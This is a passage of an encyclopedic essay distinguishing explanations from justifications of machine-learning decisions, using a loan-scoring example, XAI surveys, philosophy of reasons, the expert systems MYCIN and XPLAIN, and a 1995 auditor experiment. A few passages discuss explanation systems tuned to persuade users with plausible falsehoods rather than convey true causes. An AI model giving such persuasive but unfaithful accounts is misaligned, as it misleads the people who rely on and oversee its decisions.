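# Explaining and Justifying Machine-Learning Decisions

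## What it means to explain a decision and what it means to justify one

An explanation of a machine-learning decision describes how or why a system actually produced it. A justification gives reasons why the decision is good or acceptable, and it need not describe how the system reached it. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program derives a rule from examples, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them, and applies that rule to new cases. Banks, hospitals and courts use such programs to make decisions about people, or to advise the people who make them. The rule can be a short formula or a neural network, which is a web of millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Nobody can tell why a neural network produced a particular result just by reading those numbers.

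Attempts to make programs explain their advice go back to the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from rules supplied by human specialists. Work later slowed, then revived under the name explainable AI, or XAI. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the revival to evidence that people were not adopting many AI applications because of ethical concerns or lack of trust. Researchers hoped that users who understood a system would come to trust it. Miller calls this a running hypothesis, which seems right.

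People want more than trust from an account of a decision. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes someone who has been refused a loan. The applicant might want to know the lender's reasoning to do better next time, or to contest the decision if they suspect it rests on a false premise. The applicant can also ask whether the lender's rule was defensible, and a description of how the rule works will not settle that, however detailed it is.

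### A refused loan

Take an invented lender that scores each applicant on three inputs:

score = 0.5 × income − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.2 × years in the job

Income is in units of $10,000, and the lender approves anyone who scores 2.0 or more. An applicant who earns $40,000, has missed one payment and has spent three years in the same job scores 2.0 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.8, so the lender refuses the application.

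That sum fully explains the refusal, since nothing else went into the decision, and the applicant can check it by hand. But it doesn't settle whether the lender should have refused. If the lender had used shoe size instead of income, an equally simple sum would explain its refusals just as well without justifying them.

Justifying the refusal requires different facts, which are not in the formula: that people who score below 2.0 often default, that the three inputs are relevant to whether someone repays, and that the law allows a lender to consider them. The lender has to get the first two from repayment records and the third from statutes.

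*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) similarly divides justification into showing that a model is reliable and showing that its decisions fit the rules of the community. Developers usually test reliability by training the model on part of their data and measuring its errors on the rest. A model that does well on this test may still fail in use if the population changes or if the model relies on an accidental association in the data. The lender's records therefore support the score only for applicants who resemble past borrowers. Ordinary applicants lack the statistical and computational expertise to run such tests, so the paper assigns the testing to developers and to the authorities that make the decisions. A refused applicant can verify the explanation personally but has to take much of the justification on trust.

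Either account can hold without the other. Suppose the missed payment belongs to a stranger with the same name. The sum still explains the refusal, but the refusal is a mistake. Or suppose a loan officer never looks at the score and refuses the loan out of dislike for the applicant. The score's good record still counts in favour of refusing, but it played no part in the decision.

*A Logic of Knowing Why* (2016) distinguishes a justification, which gives a reason for believing that something is so, from an explanation, which gives a reason for its being so. The length of a flagpole's shadow, at a known time and place, can justify a belief about the pole's height, but it does not explain the height. Similarly, a low score can be good evidence that an applicant will default without being a cause of the default. Because the score is a prediction and refusing a loan is an action, a well-founded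 belief that the applicant may default is not enough to justify the refusal, which also depends on how much risk a lender ought to bear and what it owes to people who apply.

### What the surveys separate

Biran and Cotton (2017), in *Explanation and justification in machine learning*, define a model's interpretability, as Miller reports it, as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. They say a justification gives reasons why a decision is good, but does not necessarily aim to describe how the decision was actually made. According to *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2019), Biran and Cotton see two branches of research. In one, researchers build interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow their internal operations. In the other, "prediction interpretation and justification",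 researchers take an existing model and add an account of its outputs. A user can therefore receive a justification without being able to understand how the system works.

The definitions distinguish interpreting a prediction from justifying it, but the second branch of the taxonomy covers both. Someone who works out how much each input moved the applicant's score is interpreting the prediction, and someone who produces a table of default rates is justifying it.

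Silva and colleagues match the two branches to Lipton's division between transparency and post hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works, and Lipton identifies three senses of the word. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The third sense, algorithmic transparency, applies to the training procedure, for instance when one can prove that training will settle on a single solution. The loan formula is simulatable and decomposable, and if the lender had obtained the weights by ordinary linear regression, the training would be transparent too.

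Linear formulas are not always transparent. Nobody could simulate one with several thousand inputs, and Lipton notes that a compact neural network may then be easier to follow. The weights can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Likewise, the meaning of a weight of −0.8 on missed payments depends on the other inputs.

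Post hoc explanations come from a separate procedure after training, and they may convey something useful without showing how the model works. Lipton's list includes verbal accounts, pictures of what a network has learned, and comparisons with similar cases. As far as anyone knows, people also explain themselves this way, since how a person makes a decision may differ from how they later come up with reasons for it.

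Miller follows Lipton in treating explanation as post hoc interpretability, and draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to ask what people count as an explanation in ordinary life. In Miller's usage, an explanation answers a why-question, and why-questions are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another that they had expected. To explain why an image-sorting program labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", it is enough to say that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, without mentioning its eyes or wings. Similarly, an applicant who asks "why did you refuse me?" may mean "rather than my colleague, who has the same salary and started the same week". If the colleague has never missed a payment, the applicant's missed payment fully answers the question. Miller argues that extracting a chain of causes and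 displaying it is causal attribution and not necessarily explanation, because the person who receives it may be unable to use it. By that standard, even the sum that gives 1.8 does not explain the decision to some applicants.

*Explanation* in this social sense has purposes other than understanding. Miller observes that an explainer who wants to win someone's trust might put convincing that person above conveying the true cause, and might even choose a less likely explanation because it is more convincing. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) rules this out by requiring an explanation to be both an accurate proxy for the decision maker and comprehensible to humans.

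*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the XAI programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, grants that the distinction between explanation and justification seems sharp, though a justification can also be thought of as a type of explanation. It warns that someone who sets out to justify a result may end up merely trying to make the user believe it. Its example is an argument from authority, in which the makers of a medical system tell its users that the best physicians in the country contributed to it. That may have some value as a reason, but it applies equally to every piece of advice the system gives, including the wrong ones, so it may raise adoption without helping a doctor learn where the system is strong and where it is weak.

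Lipton likewise worries that developers who tune a post hoc explanation algorithm to please its audience may, deliberately or not, be tuning it to produce plausible falsehoods. People already give such explanations. Reporters and social scientists have found that some universities attributed admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when this disguised racial or gender discrimination. Persuasion is therefore a risk in both explaining and justifying a decision.

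### Conflicting uses of the two words

Not everyone distinguishes explanation from justification, either in everyday English or in technical work. *Asking Why in AI* begins from the everyday definition of an explanation as a "reason or justification" for an action or belief. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), a paper on rating the trustworthiness of websites, similarly defines explainability as the ability to provide a reason or justification after the fact.

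In *The human-AI relationship in decision-making*, Ferreira and Monteiro (2021) found that the XAI literature uses "justification" in conflicting ways. Biran and McKeown treat it as a synonym for explanation, although Biran also co-wrote the survey that separates the two. Hepenstal and colleagues make it a sub-theme of explanation. Xie and colleagues, who designed a system to help physicians read chest X-rays, treat the two as distinct. In their account, explanations concern what the program does internally with the pixels of an image, while justifications bring in information from outside the image, such as how common a disease is or the patient's history. They found that physicians were often looking for the outside information.

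The taxonomy in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2018) departs furthest from Biran and Cotton. Sheh and Monteath call any explanation of a specific decision or group of decisions a "Justification", and any explanation that aims at a wider understanding of the system "Teaching". By this definition, the sum that gives 1.8 is a justification of the refusal, although it gives no reason to think the refusal was right. Mueller and colleagues use the terms inconsistently within a single review. They write in one passage that the early expert systems could not justify their inferences, and in another that the early systems made the justification visible but not the explanation.

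Lawyers define the two words differently again. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), following Malgieri, defines explaining as identifying the main factors that led to a decision, and justifying as also showing why the decision is right and just. Explanation is then part of justification, whereas Biran and Cotton allow a justification that ignores how the decision was made. The legal definition suits a court, because the reasons a court publishes ought to be the ones it acted on. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) instead uses the philosophers' distinction between the context of discovery, in which someone reaches a result, and the context of justification, in which they give others reasons to accept it.

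"Justifiability" is a property of whole models. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) develops the idea, from Martens and Baesens, that one model is more justifiable than another if it violates fewer of the constraints imposed by a user's prior knowledge. For example, a banker might require that a score never fall when income rises, and the loan formula meets this constraint. Agreement with experts' existing beliefs is some evidence for a model, but favoring such agreement would also count against a model that had found something new and true.

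Because there is so little agreement over the labels, it is safer to look at what an account contains. As defined at the start, an explanation remains true even if the decision was terrible, while a justification holds even if the system reached the decision in a different way.

### Reasons for an act, reasons acted on, and reasons why it happened

Philosophers have drawn finer distinctions for human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) begins by distinguishing normative reasons, which count in favour of doing something, from motivating reasons, for which someone actually does it. Suppose a tax on sugary drinks will reduce obesity in children. This counts in favour of the tax, and an honest finance minister may introduce it for that reason. A corrupt minister may introduce the same tax because it will help a husband's low-sugar drinks company, which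 is a motivating reason but does not count in favour of the tax. Explanatory reasons are whatever accounts for the act, and some of them neither favour it nor motivate anyone. For example, a loan officer may be curt with an applicant because of a bad night's sleep, without considering that a reason to be curt.

Justifying a decision means giving normative reasons for it. Someone's motivating reasons explain what that person did but may not justify it. *Reasons for Action: Justification vs. Explanation*, an older entry in the same encyclopedia, describes a character called Galahad who pursues a pointless activity because of false beliefs and crazy desires. His reasons make his behaviour intelligible, but there is no good reason for it.

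There are usually normative reasons both for and against an action. If a joke is funny but will embarrass someone, there is a reason to tell it and a reason not to, and what one ought to do depends on which reason outweighs the other. The loan formula looks like a crude version of this weighing, since it counts steady employment in the applicant's favor and the missed payment against. But many philosophers doubt that reasons simply add up, or that a reason keeps the same weight in every context, whereas the formula subtracts 0.8 for a missed payment whether the applicant earns $20,000 or $200,000. Its weights would also come from correlations in old records, which may not match what ought to count.

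Whether a decision is justified also depends on which facts are taken into account. Judith Thomson imagined someone who comes home and flips a light switch, which by an unforeseeable coincidence badly burns a neighbour. Given all the facts, the person ought not to have flipped the switch, but doing so was not wrong given what anyone could have known. Similarly, a lender using a reliable credit rule will refuse some people who would have repaid in full. The lender should have lent to them given all the facts, but the refusal may be defensible given what the lender knew. This more modest sense is presumably the one in which a statistical record can justify an individual decision.

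Philosophers call whoever acts an "agent". In machine learning, agents include the people who act on a system's output, such as a loan officer with a score on the screen or a physician with an annotated X-ray. Ferreira and Monteiro stress that these people make the final decision and have to justify it to colleagues, superiors or a court. If the officer refuses a loan because the score was 1.8, the score is a motivating reason. Whether it is also a normative reason depends on the lender's evidence about the score, which the officer may never have seen.

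Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, consider programs that learn by reinforcement, trying actions and adjusting toward those that earn a numerical reward. In their view, when developers give such a program its morals through human training and feedback, the resulting agent can offer no real justification for its decisions beyond the uninformative "it maximized the reward". That answer is relevant as an explanation, but it fits everything the agent was trained to do and gives no reason in favour of any particular act. They remark that people readily accept "I thought it was the right thing to do" from someone who serves them a vegan lunch, but would hesitate to accept it from a machine.

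They also separate doing the right thing from getting things right. Suppose two people give the same sum to Doctors Without Borders, one because people are dying and the other because most doctors have brown eyes. Both do the right thing, but only the first gets things right. A program can make the same kind of mistake as the second donor. Lipton describes an image classifier that has learned to call every orange object a basketball and scores well as long as basketballs are the only orange things in the pictures.

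It is harder to say whether a program has motivating reasons at all. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) asks whether a theory of explainable AI should be modelled on human explanatory reasons, on human motivating reasons, or on something less centred on people, given that AI systems presumably lack mental states. Explaining the loan refusal doesn't require an answer. The missed payment helped produce the score of 1.8, so it is an explanatory reason for the refusal, and calling it the formula's motivating reason as well seems to add nothing.

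### The main families of methods

Researchers have built many tools for producing these accounts. Most belong to one of seven families.

| Family | What it supplies | For the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Rule traces | The rules an expert system applied, in order | The sum, then the comparison with 2.0 |
| Interpretable models | The whole decision rule, in readable form | The formula itself |
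| Feature attribution | A score for each input's push on one prediction | How far the missed payment pulled the score down |
| Counterfactuals | A change to the inputs that would have changed the decision | What it would have taken to get the loan |
| Examples | Similar cases | Past borrowers with similar records, and whether they repaid |
| Generated rationales | Reasons in ordinary language | A paragraph in the refusal letter |
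| Study of a model's internals | What the parts of a network compute | Nothing beyond three weights and a threshold |

None of these explanations justifies a decision merely by describing it accurately. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that the input scores produced by LIME and SHAP, the two best-known attribution methods, do not automatically amount to a legal or ethical justification. The paper lists four jobs that an account of a decision may have to do: state which inputs and procedures influenced the outcome, show why the standards are just, give the person a way to correct or appeal it, and name who approved the decision and who supervises that person. Doing one of these jobs does not accomplish the others. Examples come closest to justifying a decision, since the repayment history of similar borrowers is evidence about whether the refusal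 was wise, but a handful of cases picked by a program is weak evidence.

A local explanation covers one decision, as the sum does for this applicant, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, as the formula does. The two differ little for a linear rule, because the weights are the same for everybody, but they can differ greatly for a neural network. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the output, is valid only for that image, and Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

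They also differ in where the account comes from. Sheh and Monteath contrast introspective explanations, which draw on the process that made the decision, with post hoc rationalisations, which come from another system or from one that treats the decision maker as a black box. They regard the difference as a matter of degree. They also note that infinitely many explanations fit any single decision, just as infinitely many curves pass through one point. The refusal of the applicant who scored 1.8 fits the lender's formula, but it fits "refuse anyone who has missed a payment" and "refuse anyone who earns less than $45,000" equally well. Only further cases can rule out these two alternatives. The lender would approve someone with $60,000, one missed payment and a brand-new job, who scores 2.2, which rules out the first. It would also approve someone with $40,000, a clean record and a brand-new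 job, who scores exactly 2.0, which rules out the second.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the output. It is persuasive if it raises people's agreement, whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the decision is right. A faithful explanation can still be useless. Sheh and Monteath give the extreme example of a printout of the computer's memory at every step, which would be completely true but impossible for anyone to read. They think the amount of faithfulness needed depends on the purpose. If a service robot has surprised its owner with odd behaviour, a plausible story that the owner will understand may be better than the true one, but accident investigations and legal compliance require the true reason. A refused loan surely belongs with the legal cases, but the applicant may be unable to tell whether the explanation is faithful. If the refusal letter gives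 low income as the reason, the applicant cannot tell from it whether income decided the matter or whether a separate program, which never saw the formula that made the decision, chose income because people argued with that reason least.

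## MYCIN and XPLAIN: expert systems that recited their rules

The rule trace is the oldest of these methods. An expert system's rules are if-then statements, and a separate program, the interpreter, applies them to the facts of a case. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, used such rules to advise physicians on which bacteria were causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives the example that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strong evidence that it is *Neisseria*. The rule has a certainty factor of 0.8, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

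MYCIN worked backward from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules for inferring the organism's identity and checked their conditions. If it lacked the facts to check a condition, it set a new goal of finding them, either by applying other rules or by asking the physician.

Every question MYCIN asked therefore came from a rule. Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's developers, added a debugging command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team's own history of this work, the researchers saw that an English version would give a physician "a partial justification of the question". Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added HOW, for asking how MYCIN had reached a conclusion.

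MYCIN generated its English explanations directly from the code of its rules. The developers wrote all the rules with about 60 basic functions and gave each function a sentence template, so a routine could translate any rule by filling in the blanks. Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, describe an older technique called canned text, in which programmers guess the questions and store the answers in advance. Anyone who changes the code of such a program must also update the stored answers. MYCIN avoided this problem because changing a rule also changed its translation.

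### Up and down the chain

Scott and colleagues reproduce a consultation in which MYCIN has already asked fourteen questions. It now asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN restates the query as a question about why this fact is important, and prints Rule 037 with its conditions sorted into those it has settled and the one still open. In outline:

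- Settled: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen.
- Open: the patient did not catch the infection in hospital.
- Conclusion if all four hold: the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae (0.8).

The physician types WHY again to ask why the family matters. MYCIN goes up one level and prints Rule 003, which uses the family to identify the organism. Under this rule, if the culture came from a sterile site and the organism matches a member of the family in its response to air, there is strong evidence (0.9) that it is that member.

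HOW works in the opposite direction. When the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, MYCIN cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When the physician asks the same about the gram stain, MYCIN prints "You said so" and the number of question 11, where the physician had entered the result.

Both commands read from a record that Scott and colleagues call the history tree. It holds each goal, the rules MYCIN tried for it, and whether each rule succeeded. In this case the organism's identity is at the top, its family is below, and the question about the hospital is at the bottom. A physician can trace any question up to the goal of the whole consultation, or trace a conclusion down to something they typed in.

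Within its limits, this is about as faithful as an explanation can be, because the rule on the screen is the rule the interpreter used. However, *Asking Why in AI* notes that users could not inspect the LISP code that produced lists of recommended drugs, and that traces became harder to follow as the chains grew longer. A physician with enough patience could still check every step of a short chain.

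### What the rules left out

William Clancey's program GUIDON used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) reports his surprise at how little MYCIN's explanations could help students. One rule barred MYCIN from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight years old. A student who asked about it could see the rule and the goal it served, but not the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth.

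MYCIN could give correct advice without that reason. The steps from the drug to the teeth are the same for every child, so the rule's author could leave them out. Clancey found that physicians often could not justify the rules they followed either, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they had evidently not been using them. But the reason matters in unusual cases, such as a dangerous infection that no other drug will treat. A physician who knows only the rule cannot weigh the harm to the child's teeth against the danger of the infection.

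It is also hard to decide how much of the reason an explanation should give. One can always ask for another step between the drug and the teeth, and Clancey remarks that the answers soon reach the theory of chemical bonds. In his view, people are satisfied once an explanation connects with something familiar, and nobody needs to be told why black teeth are undesirable. That seems right, but whether an explanation satisfies people is a poor test of whether it is true. Medical students used to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited this account, although Clancey still considers it a useful memory aid.

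The certainty factors also hid reasons. Clancey found that in rules based on causes, the number generally combined how probable a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. A physician who saw 0.4 beside an organism could not tell how much each contributed.

Strategy, the plan behind the order of the questions, was also missing. Clancey's main example is Rule 543, which applies to bacterial meningitis when there is only circumstantial evidence of the cause. If the patient is taking corticosteroids, the rule suggests *E. coli* (0.4) and two other organisms. The medical reason is that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. But a physician might wonder why MYCIN checked for meningitis before checking whether the infection was bacterial. Whoever wrote the rule presumably chose that order on purpose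 but did not record why.

In other cases there was no plan to record. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It considered alcoholism (rule 535) before steroids (rule 543) because 535 is the smaller number. That explanation is true but useless to a student learning to diagnose meningitis. Some conditions were there only for convenience. One rule required the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. Its writers assumed that children were not alcoholics and added the age condition to avoid a pointless question, but in the printed rule it looks like medical evidence.

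Clancey uses "explain" and "justify" as synonyms in this analysis, but he wanted a justification, in the sense defined at the start, for the tetracycline rule. He wrote a program to supply something similar for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis. It restated the conditions of each rule as steps in a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule on alcoholism, it printed that an alcoholic patient may inhale secretions, which lets organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs.

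Clancey did not rewrite MYCIN's rules in those terms because, he argued, the causal story is a poor guide to diagnosis. A physician usually cannot observe how an organism entered the body, and often works it out afterwards from the diagnosis. Experts go straight from the data to the conclusion and reason about causes when something unusual needs explaining. The rules that were efficient for solving cases were therefore bad for explaining them, and adding more rules of the same kind would not have improved the explanations.

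Clancey and his colleagues originally thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. Clancey (1993) was more cautious in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, calling justifications "post-hoc design rationales" that help later readers interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct.

### XPLAIN's record of reasons

William Swartout met the same problem in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Digitalis is a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its toxic dose. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares an expert system to someone who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer knew the reasons behind the code but left them out because the program could run without them.

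In informal trials in 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the advisor and ask questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The advisor's explanation routines could not have given that answer. Swartout (1981), *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, gives a sample of their output. A user who asked why the program needed the patient's calcium level was told that the top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that the program was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. The trace for a patient with a thyroid disorder was worse. It was mostly record-keeping, and the only hint that the dose would go down was a "factor of reduction" of 0.67.

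Swartout's solution was a program, XPLAIN, that wrote the advisor and kept a record of its work. He gave it two bodies of knowledge. The domain model held facts about causes. For example, low potassium makes it more likely that parts of the heart other than its normal pacemaker will set the rhythm, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening disturbance. High calcium and too much digitalis have the same effect. The domain principles were general methods. One was, in effect, to give less of a drug when the patient has a finding that adds to the same danger as the drug.

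To apply that principle, XPLAIN searched the domain model for findings that matched the pattern. It found high calcium and low potassium, wrote a step for each into the new advisor, and stored the principle and the facts alongside those steps. It repeated this process, breaking large goals such as "administer digitalis" into smaller ones, until it reached operations as basic as arithmetic.

When a physician asked why the new advisor had asked for the potassium level, the advisor assembled its answer from this record. The first sentence stated the goal of anticipating digitalis toxicity. The next two gave the matching facts, that low potassium can lead to fibrillation by the route just described and that extra digitalis affects the heart in the same way. The last sentence gave the step of lowering the dose if potassium is low. When the physician next asked about calcium, the advisor gave a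 shorter answer that pointed out the similarity to potassium.

This answer justifies the step, since it gives a medical reason for lowering the dose. It also faithfully explains how the step got into the program, because XPLAIN had used those facts to write it. Few later methods do both. The answer could still be wrong, because an error in the domain model would produce both a bad rule and a fluent defence of it. A physician who read the defence would at least have a medical claim to dispute.

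The reasons did not cover everything either. When the program needed numerical weights, XPLAIN prompted the developer for them, so it could justify lowering the dose but presumably not the exact amount. But stating causes made some distinctions visible. The old advisor listed thyroid function and advanced age with calcium as sensitivities. Swartout came to think that they did not belong there, because they slow the kidneys' removal of the drug and do not make the heart more sensitive to it. A trace of the old program does not show this difference.

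### A new argument for the same conclusion

XPLAIN still tied its explanations to how the program worked. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Michael Wick and William Thompson (1992) objected that existing explanations were little more than detailed traces, which suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it. They loosened the tie to the program's workings by treating explanation as a separate problem, with its own knowledge and its own program to solve it.

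Lacave and Diez describe the prototype, called REX. The expert system solves the case and passes on a set of clues about its reasoning. REX filters the clues, uses a separate store of knowledge to build an argument for the conclusion, and puts the argument into English. The idea comes from how people explain their solutions. They leave out most of the steps they took, including the false starts, and may bring in considerations that played no part in finding the solution.

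With such a program attached to MYCIN, the explanation for a patient with meningitis could leave out the rule numbers and the conditions that exist only for convenience. It could simply be that steroids had weakened the patient's defences, which made *E. coli* a likely cause. A physician could follow that argument and check it against what they know of the patient. But if MYCIN had identified *E. coli* mainly because of a faulty rule about something else, the argument about steroids might still be sound, and the physician would not see the faulty rule.

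The loss of faithfulness depends on how closely the new argument has to follow the clues. *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) describes a tool for manufacturing plans that ignores the trace and reconstructs lines of reasoning that could have led to the plan. Such an account is best read as a justification. A physician deciding about one patient may lose little if the argument is good, but an engineer looking for a fault most needs the program's actual reasoning. So does a physician who wants to know whether a case is beyond the program's competence, a check that Swartout considered one of the main uses of an explanation. Starting from a conclusion and searching for support is also risky, because one can often find some support for a wrong conclusion.

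### Trace, justification and strategy

By 1990 researchers had sorted the explanations an expert system could give into three types. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, credits Clancey with the groundwork and illustrates the types with a program that diagnoses a clogged fuel filter as the cause of a stalled car.

| Type | What it supplies | For the stalled car |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | The facts and rules that led to the conclusion | The engine spluttered, and a rule links that symptom to the filter |
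| Justification | Why the rule is sound | A clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor |
| Strategy | Why the program took its steps in that order | The symptoms pointed to the fuel system, so the program checked it before the other two |

Southwick calls the justification a "deep" explanation because it depends on a model of causes underneath the rules. But a justification need not be causal. *Explanation Generation in Expert Systems* (Dobbs and Saunders, 1990) describes a similar scheme by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, in which a program might justify using a rule by stating that it applies ninety per cent of the time. This is more like the lender's repayment records than Clancey's account of the teeth. It gives a reason to rely on the rule in general, but doesn't help anyone recognise the cases where the rule doesn't apply.

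NEOMYCIN, Clancey's successor to MYCIN, is the main example of explaining strategy. It stored its plan of diagnosis as explicit rules about which task to pursue next. Southwick reports that a user asked why it mattered whether a patient had recently been in hospital. NEOMYCIN's answer was that it was looking into the patient's medical history to round out the diagnostic information, whereas MYCIN could only have printed a rule.

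A trace needs only a log of the program's work, while the other two types of explanation require someone to write down knowledge that the program doesn't need to run. This is probably why traces prevailed in commercial software. Southwick found that the standard software packages for building expert systems offered small variations on HOW and WHY, and in 2004 Lacave and Diez judged that most systems of the time gave worse explanations than MYCIN had. Researchers tested all three types with auditors in a 1995 experiment.

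### What physicians said they wanted

The developers of these systems believed that physicians would reject advice they could not question. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports a survey in which 146 physicians rated fifteen possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions came first, averaging 1.42. Portability followed at 1.14, and an understanding of its own medical knowledge at 0.99. Reasoning the way physicians do scored lower, at 0.64.

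The physicians did not demand perfection. "Never make an incorrect diagnosis" averaged −0.45, and never making an error in treatment planning averaged −0.25. These answers would make sense if the physicians expected to catch mistakes themselves, which would require seeing the program's reasoning. They were least willing to let the program become the standard for acceptable medical practice (−0.80).

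The 146 physicians were not a random sample of the profession. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were the 41 per cent who replied out of 149 Stanford faculty and local physicians affiliated with the university. Enthusiasm for computers may not have skewed the answers much, since groups that disagreed about how computers would affect medicine did not show matching differences in their demands.

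A bigger difficulty is that the questionnaire asked about explanation in general, so a physician could have given explanation the top rating with either a trace or a justification in mind. Swartout's trials suggest that at least some medical users wanted justifications, but those were a handful of conversations that he did not formally analyse. The survey also recorded what physicians said they would require, which may not predict how they would use an explanation on the screen.

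*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists persuasion, debugging and education among developers' reasons for building an explanation facility. It also argues that physicians must understand a system's advice because they are morally and legally responsible for acting on it. Southwick would judge an explanation by a stricter test than persuasion, namely whether users can act on the conclusion or reject it. An explanation can leave users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it.

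### When learned models replaced written rules

People wrote the rules in expert systems, so Clancey could ask a physician why a rule was there or look up the chemistry. Swartout could write the causes into a model before any code existed. A neural network gets its weights from training, and usually nobody has a medical or commercial reason for any one of them. A specialist can look for a reason afterwards, but there may not be one.

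The trace also lost much of its value, because a list of weights is not informative in the way a list of rules sometimes was. *Asking Why in AI* illustrates the consequences of opacity with Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from web searches. The program did very well at first and then failed, and outsiders could not find out why. Analysts identified the lack of transparency as the key problem, since they could not see how the algorithm worked or how sensitive it was to particular search terms.

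Researchers developed substitutes for the rule trace, such as saliency maps for images and, later, programs that generate written rationales for a learned model's output. Most of these explanations are post hoc, a kind that builders of expert systems rarely needed, so someone has to test whether each explanation matches the model.

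## The 1995 experiment with twenty auditors

Developers added explanations to expert systems for about twenty years with little evidence of how the explanations affected readers. According to *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, people had assumed since MYCIN, without a theoretical basis, that every such system needed to explain itself. Teach and Shortliffe's survey had recorded only what physicians said they wanted. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested explanations on twenty practising auditors.

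An auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are accurate. Some of the work is arithmetic, but much of it requires judgement, such as deciding whether the company has set aside enough money to cover bills its customers will never pay.

The auditors evaluated a simulated expert system. According to Mueller and colleagues, the researchers wrote the system's conclusions about an invented medical products company. They also wrote trace, justification and strategy explanations, the three types that Clancey's and Swartout's work had suggested.

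After a practice case that showed all three types of explanation, each auditor went through six conclusions. For each one, they rated their belief in the conclusion, chose one type of explanation to read, and rated their belief again. The difference between the two ratings measured how much the explanation had changed their belief.

Ye and Johnson found that explanations made the advice more acceptable, and that justification was the type that changed the auditors' attitudes most effectively. Mueller and colleagues report that the auditors also preferred traces and justifications to strategy explanations, and spent longer reading them.

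The researchers wrote the text by hand, so it may have been better than anything a program of the time could produce. The experiment therefore tested how a well-written justification affects auditors, whereas the commercial software of 1995 would probably have given them only a trace.

The change in belief could also have other causes. Mueller and colleagues describe a single group, with no comparison group that rated each conclusion twice without seeing an explanation. Some of the change may therefore have come from thinking about the conclusion again or from guessing what the researchers hoped to see. The auditors also chose which explanations to see. If they tended to ask for a justification when they were nearly convinced and for a trace when they suspected a mistake, justification would look more effective than it is.

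Twenty people is a small sample, but this matters less for the main result because the researchers compared each auditor's second rating with their first, which removes most of the differences between people. Small numbers are a bigger problem for a companion paper by Ye, which compares ten experts with ten novices. With groups of that size, a standard significance test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology.

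It is also unclear who the novices were. According to Mueller and colleagues, all the participants in the main experiment had more than six years' experience. If these were the same twenty people, the novices may have been new only to this kind of judgement. Or the review may be wrong, since it also calls the simulated program a medical diagnosis system.

### Why a justification might persuade

Ye and Johnson based the experiment on a model of argument from Stephen Toulmin's book *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Philosophers and logicians received the book coolly, but *The Informal Logic of Mathematical Proof* calls Toulmin's account the dominant model in the study of argument today. It sorts the parts of an argument by the job each one does. Suppose a program concludes that a company has not set aside enough for unpaid bills:

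- **Claim:** the company's allowance for unpaid bills is too low.
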